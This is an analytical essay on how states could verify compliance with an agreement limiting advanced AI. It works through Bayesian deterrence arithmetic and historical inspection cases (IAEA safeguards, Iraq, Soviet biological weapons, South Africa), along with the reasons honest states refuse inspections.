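Specialists generally regard deterrence as the main purpose of verification, according to *Timely inspection and deterrence*. If verification deters cheating, raising d should lower p. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the states that look like a particular rival would cheat if d were 50%, but only 5% would if d were 90%. With a d of 50%, the residual probability after a search that finds nothing is 11.1%. Raising d to 90% would lower it to 2.4% if the prior stayed at 20%. Because the prior also falls to 5%, the residual probability is 0.5%.

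Whether a search deters cheating depends on the rival knowing how good the search is, so a secret intelligence source can reveal cheating but can't deter it.

The states that still cheat when d is high are also probably atypical. Some will have an unusually large B, and others will have found a gap in the search. If the remaining 5% faced a d of only 50%, the residual probability would be 2.6%, about the same as if nobody had been deterred. A government should be cautious about claiming both benefits in full unless it has looked hard for gaps.

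### How often states have broken weapons treaties

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons provide a record of how states have behaved. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor civilian nuclear material, has formally found six states in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. There is no comparable inspectorate for biological weapons, so the table uses the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which names Russia and North Korea as violators in its findings for 2024. For chemical weapons, the treaty organisation's investigators have attributed to the Syrian government attacks made after it joined the treaty.

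| Treaty | Parties | Established violators | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | about 190 | 6 | 3% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 186 | 2 | 1% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | 1 | 0.5% |

These counts are minimums, and they depend on who is judging. A historical count for biological weapons would add at least South Africa, which ran a secret programme under apartheid. The U.S. Department of State also has "compliance concerns" about China and Iran under the Biological Weapons Convention. It uses that label when the facts or the law are too uncertain for a finding. It keeps some findings classified, and it reports that the United States complied with all its obligations.

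Violations also differ in seriousness. According to the same document, Iran breached the nuclear treaty in 2024 by failing to cooperate fully with an IAEA investigation and withholding design information, but it did not make a nuclear weapon that year. Syria's breach, an undeclared reactor, is closer to a covert AI project.

Even a few violators can do great harm. Erath (2026) notes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite the ban.

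The shares in the table probably understate how likely a country that could build advanced AI is to cheat, because most parties to these treaties had neither the means nor much reason to break them. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 parties to the nuclear treaty had both. Six violators would then be 15% of them. The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments of the biological weapons treaty, kept a large biological weapons programme. An AI agreement would depend above all on a few capable states, and there are too few similar past cases to estimate reliably how often such states cheat.

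The record also omits violations that nobody found. If observers had detected only half the violators, the true rate would be 30% rather than 15%. We can't work out the fraction detected from the known cases, some of which came to light partly because a government confessed. DefenceTalk's *State Department Issues Report Card on Weapons Agreements* describes American praise for Libya's decision to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty in 1975, and the United States publicly accused it of violations in 1984. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992, so a count of admitted violators in 1990 would have missed the largest one.

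Accusations can remain in dispute for years. In February 2026 American officials said that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that their evidence included a magnitude 2.75 seismic event, recorded in Kazakhstan, which they considered a probable explosion. China denied the accusation. Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026) reports that the head of the international test-ban monitoring organisation said it had identified no event matching a nuclear test that day, and that later analyses had not changed this. The three treaties in the table don't cover testing, but disputed accusations can make violations of any treaty hard to count. Some accusations will also be false, and including them would make the count too high.

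Six nuclear cases can therefore support a prior of 3%, 15% or 30%, depending on the denominator and on how many violators escaped detection. To bring the residual probability down to 1%, a government with a 3% prior needs a search with a 67% chance of detecting a violation (d), while one with a 30% prior needs a d of almost 98%.

These figures are also per country. If 30 states each had an independent 2% chance of running a covert project, the chance that at least one did would be 45%.

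### What would a state gain by defecting on AI?

If secret AI were worth more than secret weapons, states would be more likely to cheat than the weapons record suggests. A government that alone had superintelligence, and could control it, might be able to defeat its rivals' defences and grow its economy faster than theirs. An agreement could increase the benefit of cheating, since a covert project would not have to be fast if everyone else had stopped. If B were 1,000 and C were still 5, d would have to be 99.5%. By the rule of three, inspectors would need about 600 trials without a miss to support that figure at 95% confidence.

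In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, Scher (2025) accepts that the perceived benefits could be very high. He compares Nvidia, then worth about $4 trillion, with the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs, the chemicals that governments restricted to protect the ozone layer. A company's value and a market's size aren't directly comparable, but the gap gives some idea of how much more money is at stake in AI.

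He nevertheless thinks states have more reason to comply than they do with weapons agreements. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over opponents, whereas a superintelligence that its makers could not control would kill everyone, including them. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from building one in secret, even if it were sure it would not be caught.

The disagreement is largely about how likely a government thinks it is to lose control. Call that probability u, the gain from a controlled system V and the loss from an uncontrolled one L. Then

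B = (1 − u)V − uL

Suppose V is 100 and L is 1,000. If u is zero, B is 100 and d must be above 95% to deter cheating. If u is 5%, B falls to 45 and d must be above 90%. Once u is above about 9%, B is negative, and the state has no reason to cheat even if d is zero. So Scher's argument can work even if a government isn't certain of disaster, provided it counts the disaster as much worse than the prize is good.

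But a state does have to believe in the danger, and Scher acknowledges that people do not yet universally see AI as dangerous, as they do nuclear weapons. Governments that signed because they feared superintelligence would have a low or negative B. A government that signed to slow down its rivals, or because other states pressed it to, might still have a large B. The two presidents currently show little sign of that fear in their public positions, so it would be unwise to base a low prior on it.

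A state could also plan to stop short of superintelligence. A hidden system that was merely better than its rivals' at breaking into networks or designing weapons might bring large benefits with a much smaller risk of losing control. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, because nobody knows where the edge is. That is a good reason not to attempt this plan, but an overconfident government might think it could stop in time. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a state would secretly try to build superintelligence than to doubt that it would commit a smaller violation.

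### Fear of the other side's cheating

A government that doesn't want to dominate anyone might still cheat because it expects its rival to. Scher worries that if the United States and China knew inspectors were about to start monitoring their chips, each would divert some and assign top scientists to a secret project. He adds that if an agreement gave a year's notice, a government might use the year to build a hidden data centre.

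The deterrence inequality can include this fear. Let r be the probability that the rival cheats, and K the harm to a state if its rival has a project and it does not. If a hidden project would prevent that harm, the benefit of cheating rises from B to B + rK. Suppose B is 10, C is 5, K is 100 and d is 75%. A state that trusts its rival completely will comply, since deterrence then requires a d of only 67%. If it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 5%, it will cheat, because the benefit exceeds 15, the most that these values of C and d can deter.

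If the same figures apply to both states, two outcomes are stable. Either both comply or both cheat, because each expects the other to do the same. Raising d to 90% would raise the tipping point from 5% to 35%, so the agreement could survive much more suspicion.

The dispute over the alleged Chinese nuclear test shows how an accusation can reinforce this cycle. The Los Angeles Times reported that China's ambassador called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume nuclear testing.

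If the feared harm is an uncontrolled superintelligence, a second secret project would not protect a country from the first. A government that shared Scher's view would therefore want to find and stop its rival's project, and would gain nothing by building its own. Fear is a stronger motive for cheating when the rival's system would be dangerous but controllable, because a state might then need a similar system to defend itself.

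### Forecasts of defection

No published forecast or expert survey appears to give a probability that a state would break an agreement to limit advanced AI. No such agreement exists, so any estimate would have to make assumptions about its monitoring, its penalties and its members' reasons for joining.

Forecasts of cheating are also hard to score. Forecasters learn from questions whose answers eventually become known, and the answer to "Will this state run a covert project within five years?" may never be known if the project stays hidden. Forecasters could instead predict whether one party will publicly accuse another of cheating within five years, which can be checked. To turn that forecast into a prior, though, a government would still have to estimate how many violations go undetected and how many accusations are false.

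## How well have inspectors judged absence before?

Several times since the 1970s, inspectors or intelligence agencies have had to judge whether a country was hiding a weapons programme, and later events showed whether they were right. Their record gives a rough idea of what a real search can detect.

The IAEA has the longest experience, and it describes its method in unusual detail.

### The IAEA's targets

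The IAEA first sets the smallest amount of nuclear material worth finding, which it calls a significant quantity. Its safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for manufacturing losses. The significant quantity serves the same purpose as the minimum size of a covert AI project. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb.

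| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | the same | 1–3 weeks |
| Either, inside used reactor fuel | the same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They determine how often inspectors visit. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of unused plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

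Critics have long argued that the quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so a state could in principle take enough for a bomb without reaching the agency's threshold.

Some of the IAEA's targets include a detection probability. In one of its examples, inspectors check fresh fuel with a 50% chance of noticing a gross defect. But the agency doesn't publish a prior probability that any given state is cheating. Its analysts work out every technically plausible route to a bomb without considering the state's intentions. This spares the agency from ranking its members by trustworthiness, but it also means nobody can use its published findings to calculate the remaining probability that a state is cheating.

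### The broader conclusion

For decades, inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared. The discovery of secret programmes in the early 1990s led the agency to look for undeclared material too, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report more, including its uranium mines and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

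If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the protocol, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities. To do so, the agency must review everything it knows about the state and find no indication of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, or undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country.

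For 2025, the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states, according to an EU (2026) statement to its board. It was still evaluating another 63. The IAEA also reported a total of 75 for 2024, when 182 states had comprehensive agreements and 137 of those also had the protocol in force. For most of the others, it could conclude only that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities, which doesn't rule out undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

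The agency writes that "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance" and that it seeks to provide "credible assurances", but it puts no percentage on its confidence. It sets detection targets for individual states, which would help outsiders judge how strong the conclusion is, but it keeps them in internal documents.

The agency has found six states in breach of their obligations, and none had received the broader conclusion before the breach. That is encouraging, though states that volunteer for stricter inspection are probably more honest than average. A mistaken conclusion could also be hard to correct, because the agency may inspect some sites less intensively after reaching it.

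The IAEA is willing to withhold a verdict. In 2024 it drew no conclusion for 15 states with little or no nuclear material, because their agreements followed an outdated text that limited what it could check. In Iran, inspectors lost access to the main sites after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. The IAEA reminded Iran of its detection deadline the following month (IAEA, 2026). The agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to the Times of Israel (*UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

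### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted regular inspections. Inspectors counted the fuel at its declared research reactors, and the numbers matched Iraq's reports. They checked again in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and found all the highly enriched fuel still there.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they had uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme with thousands of staff. Much of the work had taken place in buildings that were not on the inspectors' list at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had visited for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says the safeguards system "largely missed" the programme. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI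 Treaties* (Baker, 2023) says Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

Iraq's declaration was correct about the fuel but incomplete, and years of clean reports provided almost no evidence about buildings that inspectors never entered.

Even the finding about declared fuel was less reassuring than it looked. Iraq had begun preparing to extract the uranium from that fuel for a single bomb when the war interrupted the plan. Inspectors learned of it only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

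Intelligence agencies did little better. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list at the start of the air war, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. Western analysts had noticed Iraq buying parts for gas centrifuges but missed a larger effort to enrich uranium with calutrons, which use huge electromagnets. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War but abandoned them as inefficient, and few analysts expected anyone to build them again. Inspectors found them with the help of an Iraqi engineer who defected in 1991. The analysts had looked for the programme they would have built themselves, and someone looking for a covert AI project could make the same mistake by assuming it would resemble a commercial data centre.

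### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors. Around the time it came into force in 1975, Soviet officials set up a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons alongside the military's own laboratories. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

The strongest early clue came from an accident that caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a release from a nearby military laboratory, but several prominent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody from outside could go and check. A team of American and Russian researchers finally investigated there in 1992 and 1993, and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a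 narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

American officials had also weakened their own case by accusing the Soviet Union in 1981 of supplying fungal toxins for use in South-East Asia. They based the accusation on yellow spots on leaves, which independent scientists later identified as bee droppings. People who doubted that accusation had some reason to doubt the one about Sverdlovsk too, even though the Sverdlovsk accusation was true.

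The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the programme. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and restricted what they could see, but the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to ask, and they left convinced that the programme was real. President Yeltsin acknowledged it a year later. The main military laboratories never opened to foreign inspectors.

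This case should lower confidence that large projects leak. About 15 years passed between Biopreparat's creation and Pasechnik's defection. If that delay were typical, the chance of an insider revealing such a program would be only 6 or 7% per year. One case from a closed society can't establish a rate, and an AI company's engineers would probably be harder to keep quiet than Soviet scientists. But a covert training run may last only a few months, so even if leaks were much more likely, one might not come in time.

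Soviet experts also paid a return visit to American laboratories in December 1991. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, so there was no programme to find. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that the visit persuaded him the American programme no longer existed, but that his superiors wanted a report saying the opposite. A state that has no programme and admits inspectors can therefore still fail to convince a government that has already made up its mind.

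### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

UN inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's remaining chemical weapons during the 1990s, left the country in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. By then, American intelligence agencies had judged with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. Most of them also believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The agencies also judged with high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of Iraq's weapons programmes, in effect counting the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

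The UN team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, led by Hans Blix, carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and a small number of empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles. Blix later said that his inspectors had followed intelligence tips to about three dozen sites and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. If each tip had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that all 36 would be wrong was 2.3%. Tips from the same few sources are not independent, so the evidence was weaker than this figure implies, but it still pointed clearly to an absence of such weapons.

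The IAEA was responsible for nuclear inspections in Iraq. In March 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. He also said that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, and that aluminium tubes which American officials had linked to centrifuges were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

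The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched the occupied country. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. An American commission found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

Even an occupying army couldn't completely establish absence in Iraq. The Survey Group said in 2005 that it could not rule out unofficial transfers of small amounts of material to Syria. Over the following years, American troops found thousands of old chemical shells and bombs, mostly corroded and left over from before 1991. These finds made it literally false that Iraq had no chemical weapons, though it was still true that it had no usable stockpile and no active programme.

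### Why missing records looked like hidden weapons

Much of the case against Iraq rested on weapons that inspectors called unaccounted for. They calculated this quantity by taking what Iraq had made or imported and subtracting what it had used and what they had seen destroyed. For example, Iraq claimed to have used 19,500 chemical bombs during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the figure at about 13,000. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that 6,500 bombs were therefore unaccounted for, and that they could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The following month, he warned against concluding that weapons existed just because they were unaccounted for.

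Many people concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in the summer of 1991 without inspectors present and kept few records, so it could not prove what it had destroyed. It had also lied repeatedly, denying until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. Saddam Hussein also had reasons to leave some doubt about whether Iraq was still armed with them.

By the Law of Likelihood, Iraq's missing records were strong evidence of hidden weapons only if Iraq would probably have had records after destroying the weapons secretly. Suppose a state that hid its weapons would lack proof of destruction 95% of the time, and a state that destroyed them secretly would lack it 80% of the time. Missing records would then raise a 20% prior probability of hidden weapons to only 23%. Analysts who treated the missing records as near-proof ignored how poorly the Iraqi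 government documented what it did in secret.

Officials also often cited Kamel's revelations about Iraq's past programmes, but gave little weight to his statement to UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Meanwhile, an Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile biological laboratories that he later admitted he had made up. American analysts relied heavily on him although no American intelligence officer had questioned him about his claims before the war.

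The failure before 1991 made the later one more likely. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq did not want to do so again, and they came to demand proof that it had no weapons, which it couldn't supply. Assuming the worst reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and the one about Iraq contributed to a war.

### South Africa after 1991

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It signed its safeguards agreement that September, and four days later the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's list of nuclear sites and material was complete. Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, called this the "completeness investigation" (Stumpf 1995).

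The inspectors had to establish how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made. Nearly all of it came from a single pilot enrichment plant, which had already closed. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how the team compared operating records from the time with the accounts of nuclear material, and analysed the material itself. The inspectors needed extensive help from the South African authorities, who let them into closed plants and showed them historical records.

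The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant as natural uranium must leave in the enriched product or the depleted waste, or remain in the equipment. If inspectors know how much uranium went in and how the plant ran, they can calculate the most weapons material it could have made and compare that with what the state has declared. A declaration far below the maximum would point to hidden uranium.

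The IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992) found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. But South Africa had not yet told the inspectors about the nuclear bombs it had built. Its officials feared that an earlier admission would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The inspectors had become suspicious on their own, because the country held a large stock of weapons-grade uranium metal that was hard to explain without a weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993.

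The agency then added nuclear weapons specialists to the team, and von Baeckmann and colleagues report that the team's task grew to include assessing the former weapons programme. According to the Belfer Center at Harvard, the agency had concluded by September 1993 that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with the declared amount. Inspectors were still checking the low-enriched uranium.

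South Africa's records also had gaps. *South Africa* (2023), an archived news item, reports that the government said it had destroyed the weapons' components, drawings and software before the inspectors arrived. This didn't lead to the same kind of dispute as in Iraq, because the surviving records let the inspectors account for the uranium, even though they couldn't see everything that South Africa had done with it. Uranium was the scarce ingredient, and the drawings were of little use without it.

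Some doubt remained about South Africa too. One estimate put the unexplained difference in its uranium accounts at about two bombs' worth, though imperfect measurements at an old plant may have caused the difference. South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol only in 2002, so the agency could not draw its broader conclusion about the country until at least 11 years after inspections began. No evidence of hidden material or weapons has emerged since.

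### What separated the good judgments from the bad

| Case | Access | Records | Insiders | Judgment at the time | What proved true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq before 1991 | Declared sites only | Accurate for declared fuel | None until 1991 | Declared fuel all present | Large secret programme |
| Soviet Union, 1975–92 | None until 1991 | None available | Senior defector in 1989 | Suspicion, much disputed | Very large secret programme |
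| Iraq, 2002–03 | Wide, for under four months | Missing for weapons destroyed in secret | One fabricator, one truthful witness | Agencies: weapons exist. Inspectors: none found | No stockpiles or nuclear programme |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | Wide, including closed plants | Detailed for uranium production | Officials cooperated | Declared uranium consistent with production | Nothing found to contradict it |

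Inspectors' access to sites mattered most. Both misses happened when inspectors could not enter the places where the work was going on. The two accurate judgments, about South Africa and about Iraq in 2003, came after inspectors had gained access. Access was still not enough in 2003, because the governments that had to decide did not trust the inspectors' reports.

Material accounts helped inspectors when they followed something physical through a few known places. South African uranium came from one main plant, but Iraqi bombs had passed through several factories and a long war, and nobody could reconstruct the number of bombs to within several thousand. A material account is only as reliable as its least certain entry, and an unexplained gap doesn't show where the missing items are or whether they exist.

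Defectors exposed the Soviet programme and Iraq's calutrons, but Curveball misled the agencies that relied on him. Inspectors could test the truthful accounts at sites the defectors had described. In early 2003, they also visited a site Curveball had described and found that its layout did not fit his story, but the agencies did not withdraw his claims before the war.

The IAEA changed its method in response to its failure in Iraq. As evidence came in from the inspections of 2002 and 2003, ElBaradei moved towards the right answer, while the intelligence agencies, which received the same evidence, barely changed their assessments. A practical test for any future verifier is to write down before a search what result would lower its suspicion, and by how much.

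Baker is fairly hopeful about the nuclear record as a whole. He finds no known major failures under the strongest system in each of three groups of treaties, which cover the spread of weapons, American and Soviet arsenals, and nuclear tests. The failures he identifies occurred under weaker, earlier systems. But by his count, the strong systems faced at most a few known serious violations. If there were three and inspectors caught all three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

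### Chips and fissile material

The nuclear analogy works best for chips. Baker explains that inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling one is relatively simple. Allison and Herzog add that the last stages of bomb-making can take place in small laboratories that outsiders have little chance of seeing. Advanced chips could play a role in AI similar to that of uranium and plutonium, while research on algorithms would be the part that outsiders can't see.

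Inspectors have also watched factories. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could similarly watch the few factories that make advanced chips.

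Inspectors could check compute use with the method used in South Africa. They would calculate the most operations that a declared data centre could have performed, then subtract those its records account for. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s running for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. Even if the records accounted for 99% of them, the remaining 1.3 × 10^24 would be enough for a training run above MIRI's proposed ceiling. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants, where a 1% error on 8 tonnes of plutonium processed a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. They compensate with cameras, seals and frequent checks, and AI inspectors would have to do something similar.

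Dual use is a bigger problem for chips than for uranium. An instrument can distinguish ordinary reactor fuel, usually enriched to less than 5%, from weapons material at around 90%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge what a system can do as well as what is present. A chip also keeps no permanent physical trace of its past computations. In 1992, by contrast, IAEA inspectors analysed samples of North Korean nuclear waste and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

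The comparison with nuclear inspections is weakest for trained models. Plutonium accounting works because moving 8 kg to a hidden site leaves the declared site 8 kg short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. South Africa could melt down its bombs and let inspectors measure the uranium, but a government that deleted a forbidden model would have no comparable way to show that it had kept no copy.

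### Baker's lessons for AI, and what has changed since

Baker's 2023 study examines a narrow case in which states verify rules on large-scale training through mechanisms in the chips themselves. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than ones that states have already managed in nuclear arms control. For example, states would have to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be no higher than what states accept for nuclear inspections.

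He attaches two conditions. Engineers first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owners' data. Governments also need to set up a limited system early and strengthen it later, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. For instance, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones.

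Later work makes this conclusion look more conditional. Baker and other colleagues acknowledged in a 2025 RAND working paper that the first requirement is still unmet. For now they would rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which the cases of Iraq and the Soviet Union suggest can be decisive but slow. Some proposals also now go beyond the case Baker studied, which was AI development using thousands of chips in data centres. His cost estimate doesn't cover a search for 16 chips in an ordinary building.

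Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47% of cases, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national ones did. Based on these findings, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, with on-site inspections to follow up anything unusual. The figures are better evidence of which methods states will accept than of which ones detect cheating, because a method can be common in treaties without being effective.

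They also identify two practical differences from earlier inspectorates. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to hire people who could recognise a hidden project. The inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI inspectors might have to revise theirs every 6 to 24 months.

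Allison and Herzog, who study how AI might help states build nuclear weapons secretly, observe that detection has tended to improve in bursts after crises. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led to closer analysis of trade. Methods of hiding tend to improve more steadily. Nuclear inspectors had time to learn from Iraq because it had not finished a bomb when they discovered its programme, but inspectors looking for advanced AI might discover their first serious miss too late to learn from it.

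## What does a refusal to open up reveal?

How much a suspected state's refusal to admit inspectors reveals depends on how often honest states also refuse. Other governments tend to treat a refusal as an admission of guilt, because they assume a state with nothing to hide would let inspectors in.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a covert project, and that 80% of cheating states and 60% of honest states would refuse an inspection. Among 1,000 such states, 80 cheating states and 540 honest ones would refuse, so the probability that a refusing state is cheating is 80/620, or 13%. If only 5% of honest states would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability to 64%.

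Repeated refusals add less evidence than they seem to. With the 80% and 60% figures, ten independent refusals would raise a 10% suspicion to 66%. But refusals, like searches, may not be independent, because a state can refuse for the same reason each time.

A refusal still leaves the government worse off, because the search that might have lowered its suspicion never takes place.

### Why honest states keep inspectors out

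Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms when doing so could save them money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by giving its rival enough access. They argue that states withhold this access because it exposes other things too. For example, inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

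In their model, one state can try to arm in secret during each period. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. A state that is found out loses the reward for complying, which is worth at most S, while new weapons would bring it a gain of G. Leaving out a discount for delay, a deal can keep the state honest if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

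Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. Monitors then need a τ of at least 39% if λ is 10%, and at least 94% if λ is 20%. A state that could arm quickly therefore has to accept much closer monitoring.

Access also has an upper limit. Beyond some point, the monitoring side would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, no inspection suits both, and even a state that would have kept the deal refuses. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if access exposed nothing useful, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Only in that case would a refusal be nearly conclusive evidence that a state was cheating or planned to.

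A country can refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because its stocks were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried that revealing the "bareness of the cupboard" might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A rival who took the refusal as a sign of hidden weapons would have mistaken weakness for strength. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory.

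In Iraq, misreading a refusal to open up contributed to a war. Inspectors in the 1990s wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the security service that had concealed his weapons programmes and also protected him personally. The United States was meanwhile trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and Coe and Vaynman cite reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these palaces and offices. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq could also be protecting Saddam.

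Coe and Vaynman note that Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it may have had more to protect than Saddam's safety.

### Where AI data centres fall

How often honest states refuse to open up depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables, distinguishability and integration, to classify 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who checks one thing also sees many others.

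| | Low integration | High integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements, with varied monitoring | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

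Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", because inspectors need close access and states can't safely give it. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. A technology can also move between categories. American and Soviet satellites were once specialised and easy to tell apart, but by the late 1970s the same spacecraft could repair a satellite or sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans struggled to show that it didn't belong there.

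Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone, but their data cover complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and leave out components such as microprocessors.

How easily inspectors can detect a violation at a data centre depends on what an agreement forbids. If it bans every large unregistered cluster, inspectors can look for buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, which is closer to counting warships. If it allows large data centres and bans only some uses of them, a forbidden training run looks the same from outside as a permitted one. Under either rule, a cluster of 16 chips is hard to distinguish from an ordinary server room.

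Civilian and security uses are highly integrated in every case, since one data centre may serve hospitals, an AI company's research and an intelligence agency. Daley places frontier computing between missiles and biotechnology for these reasons. A monitor checking one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and which sites support national security.

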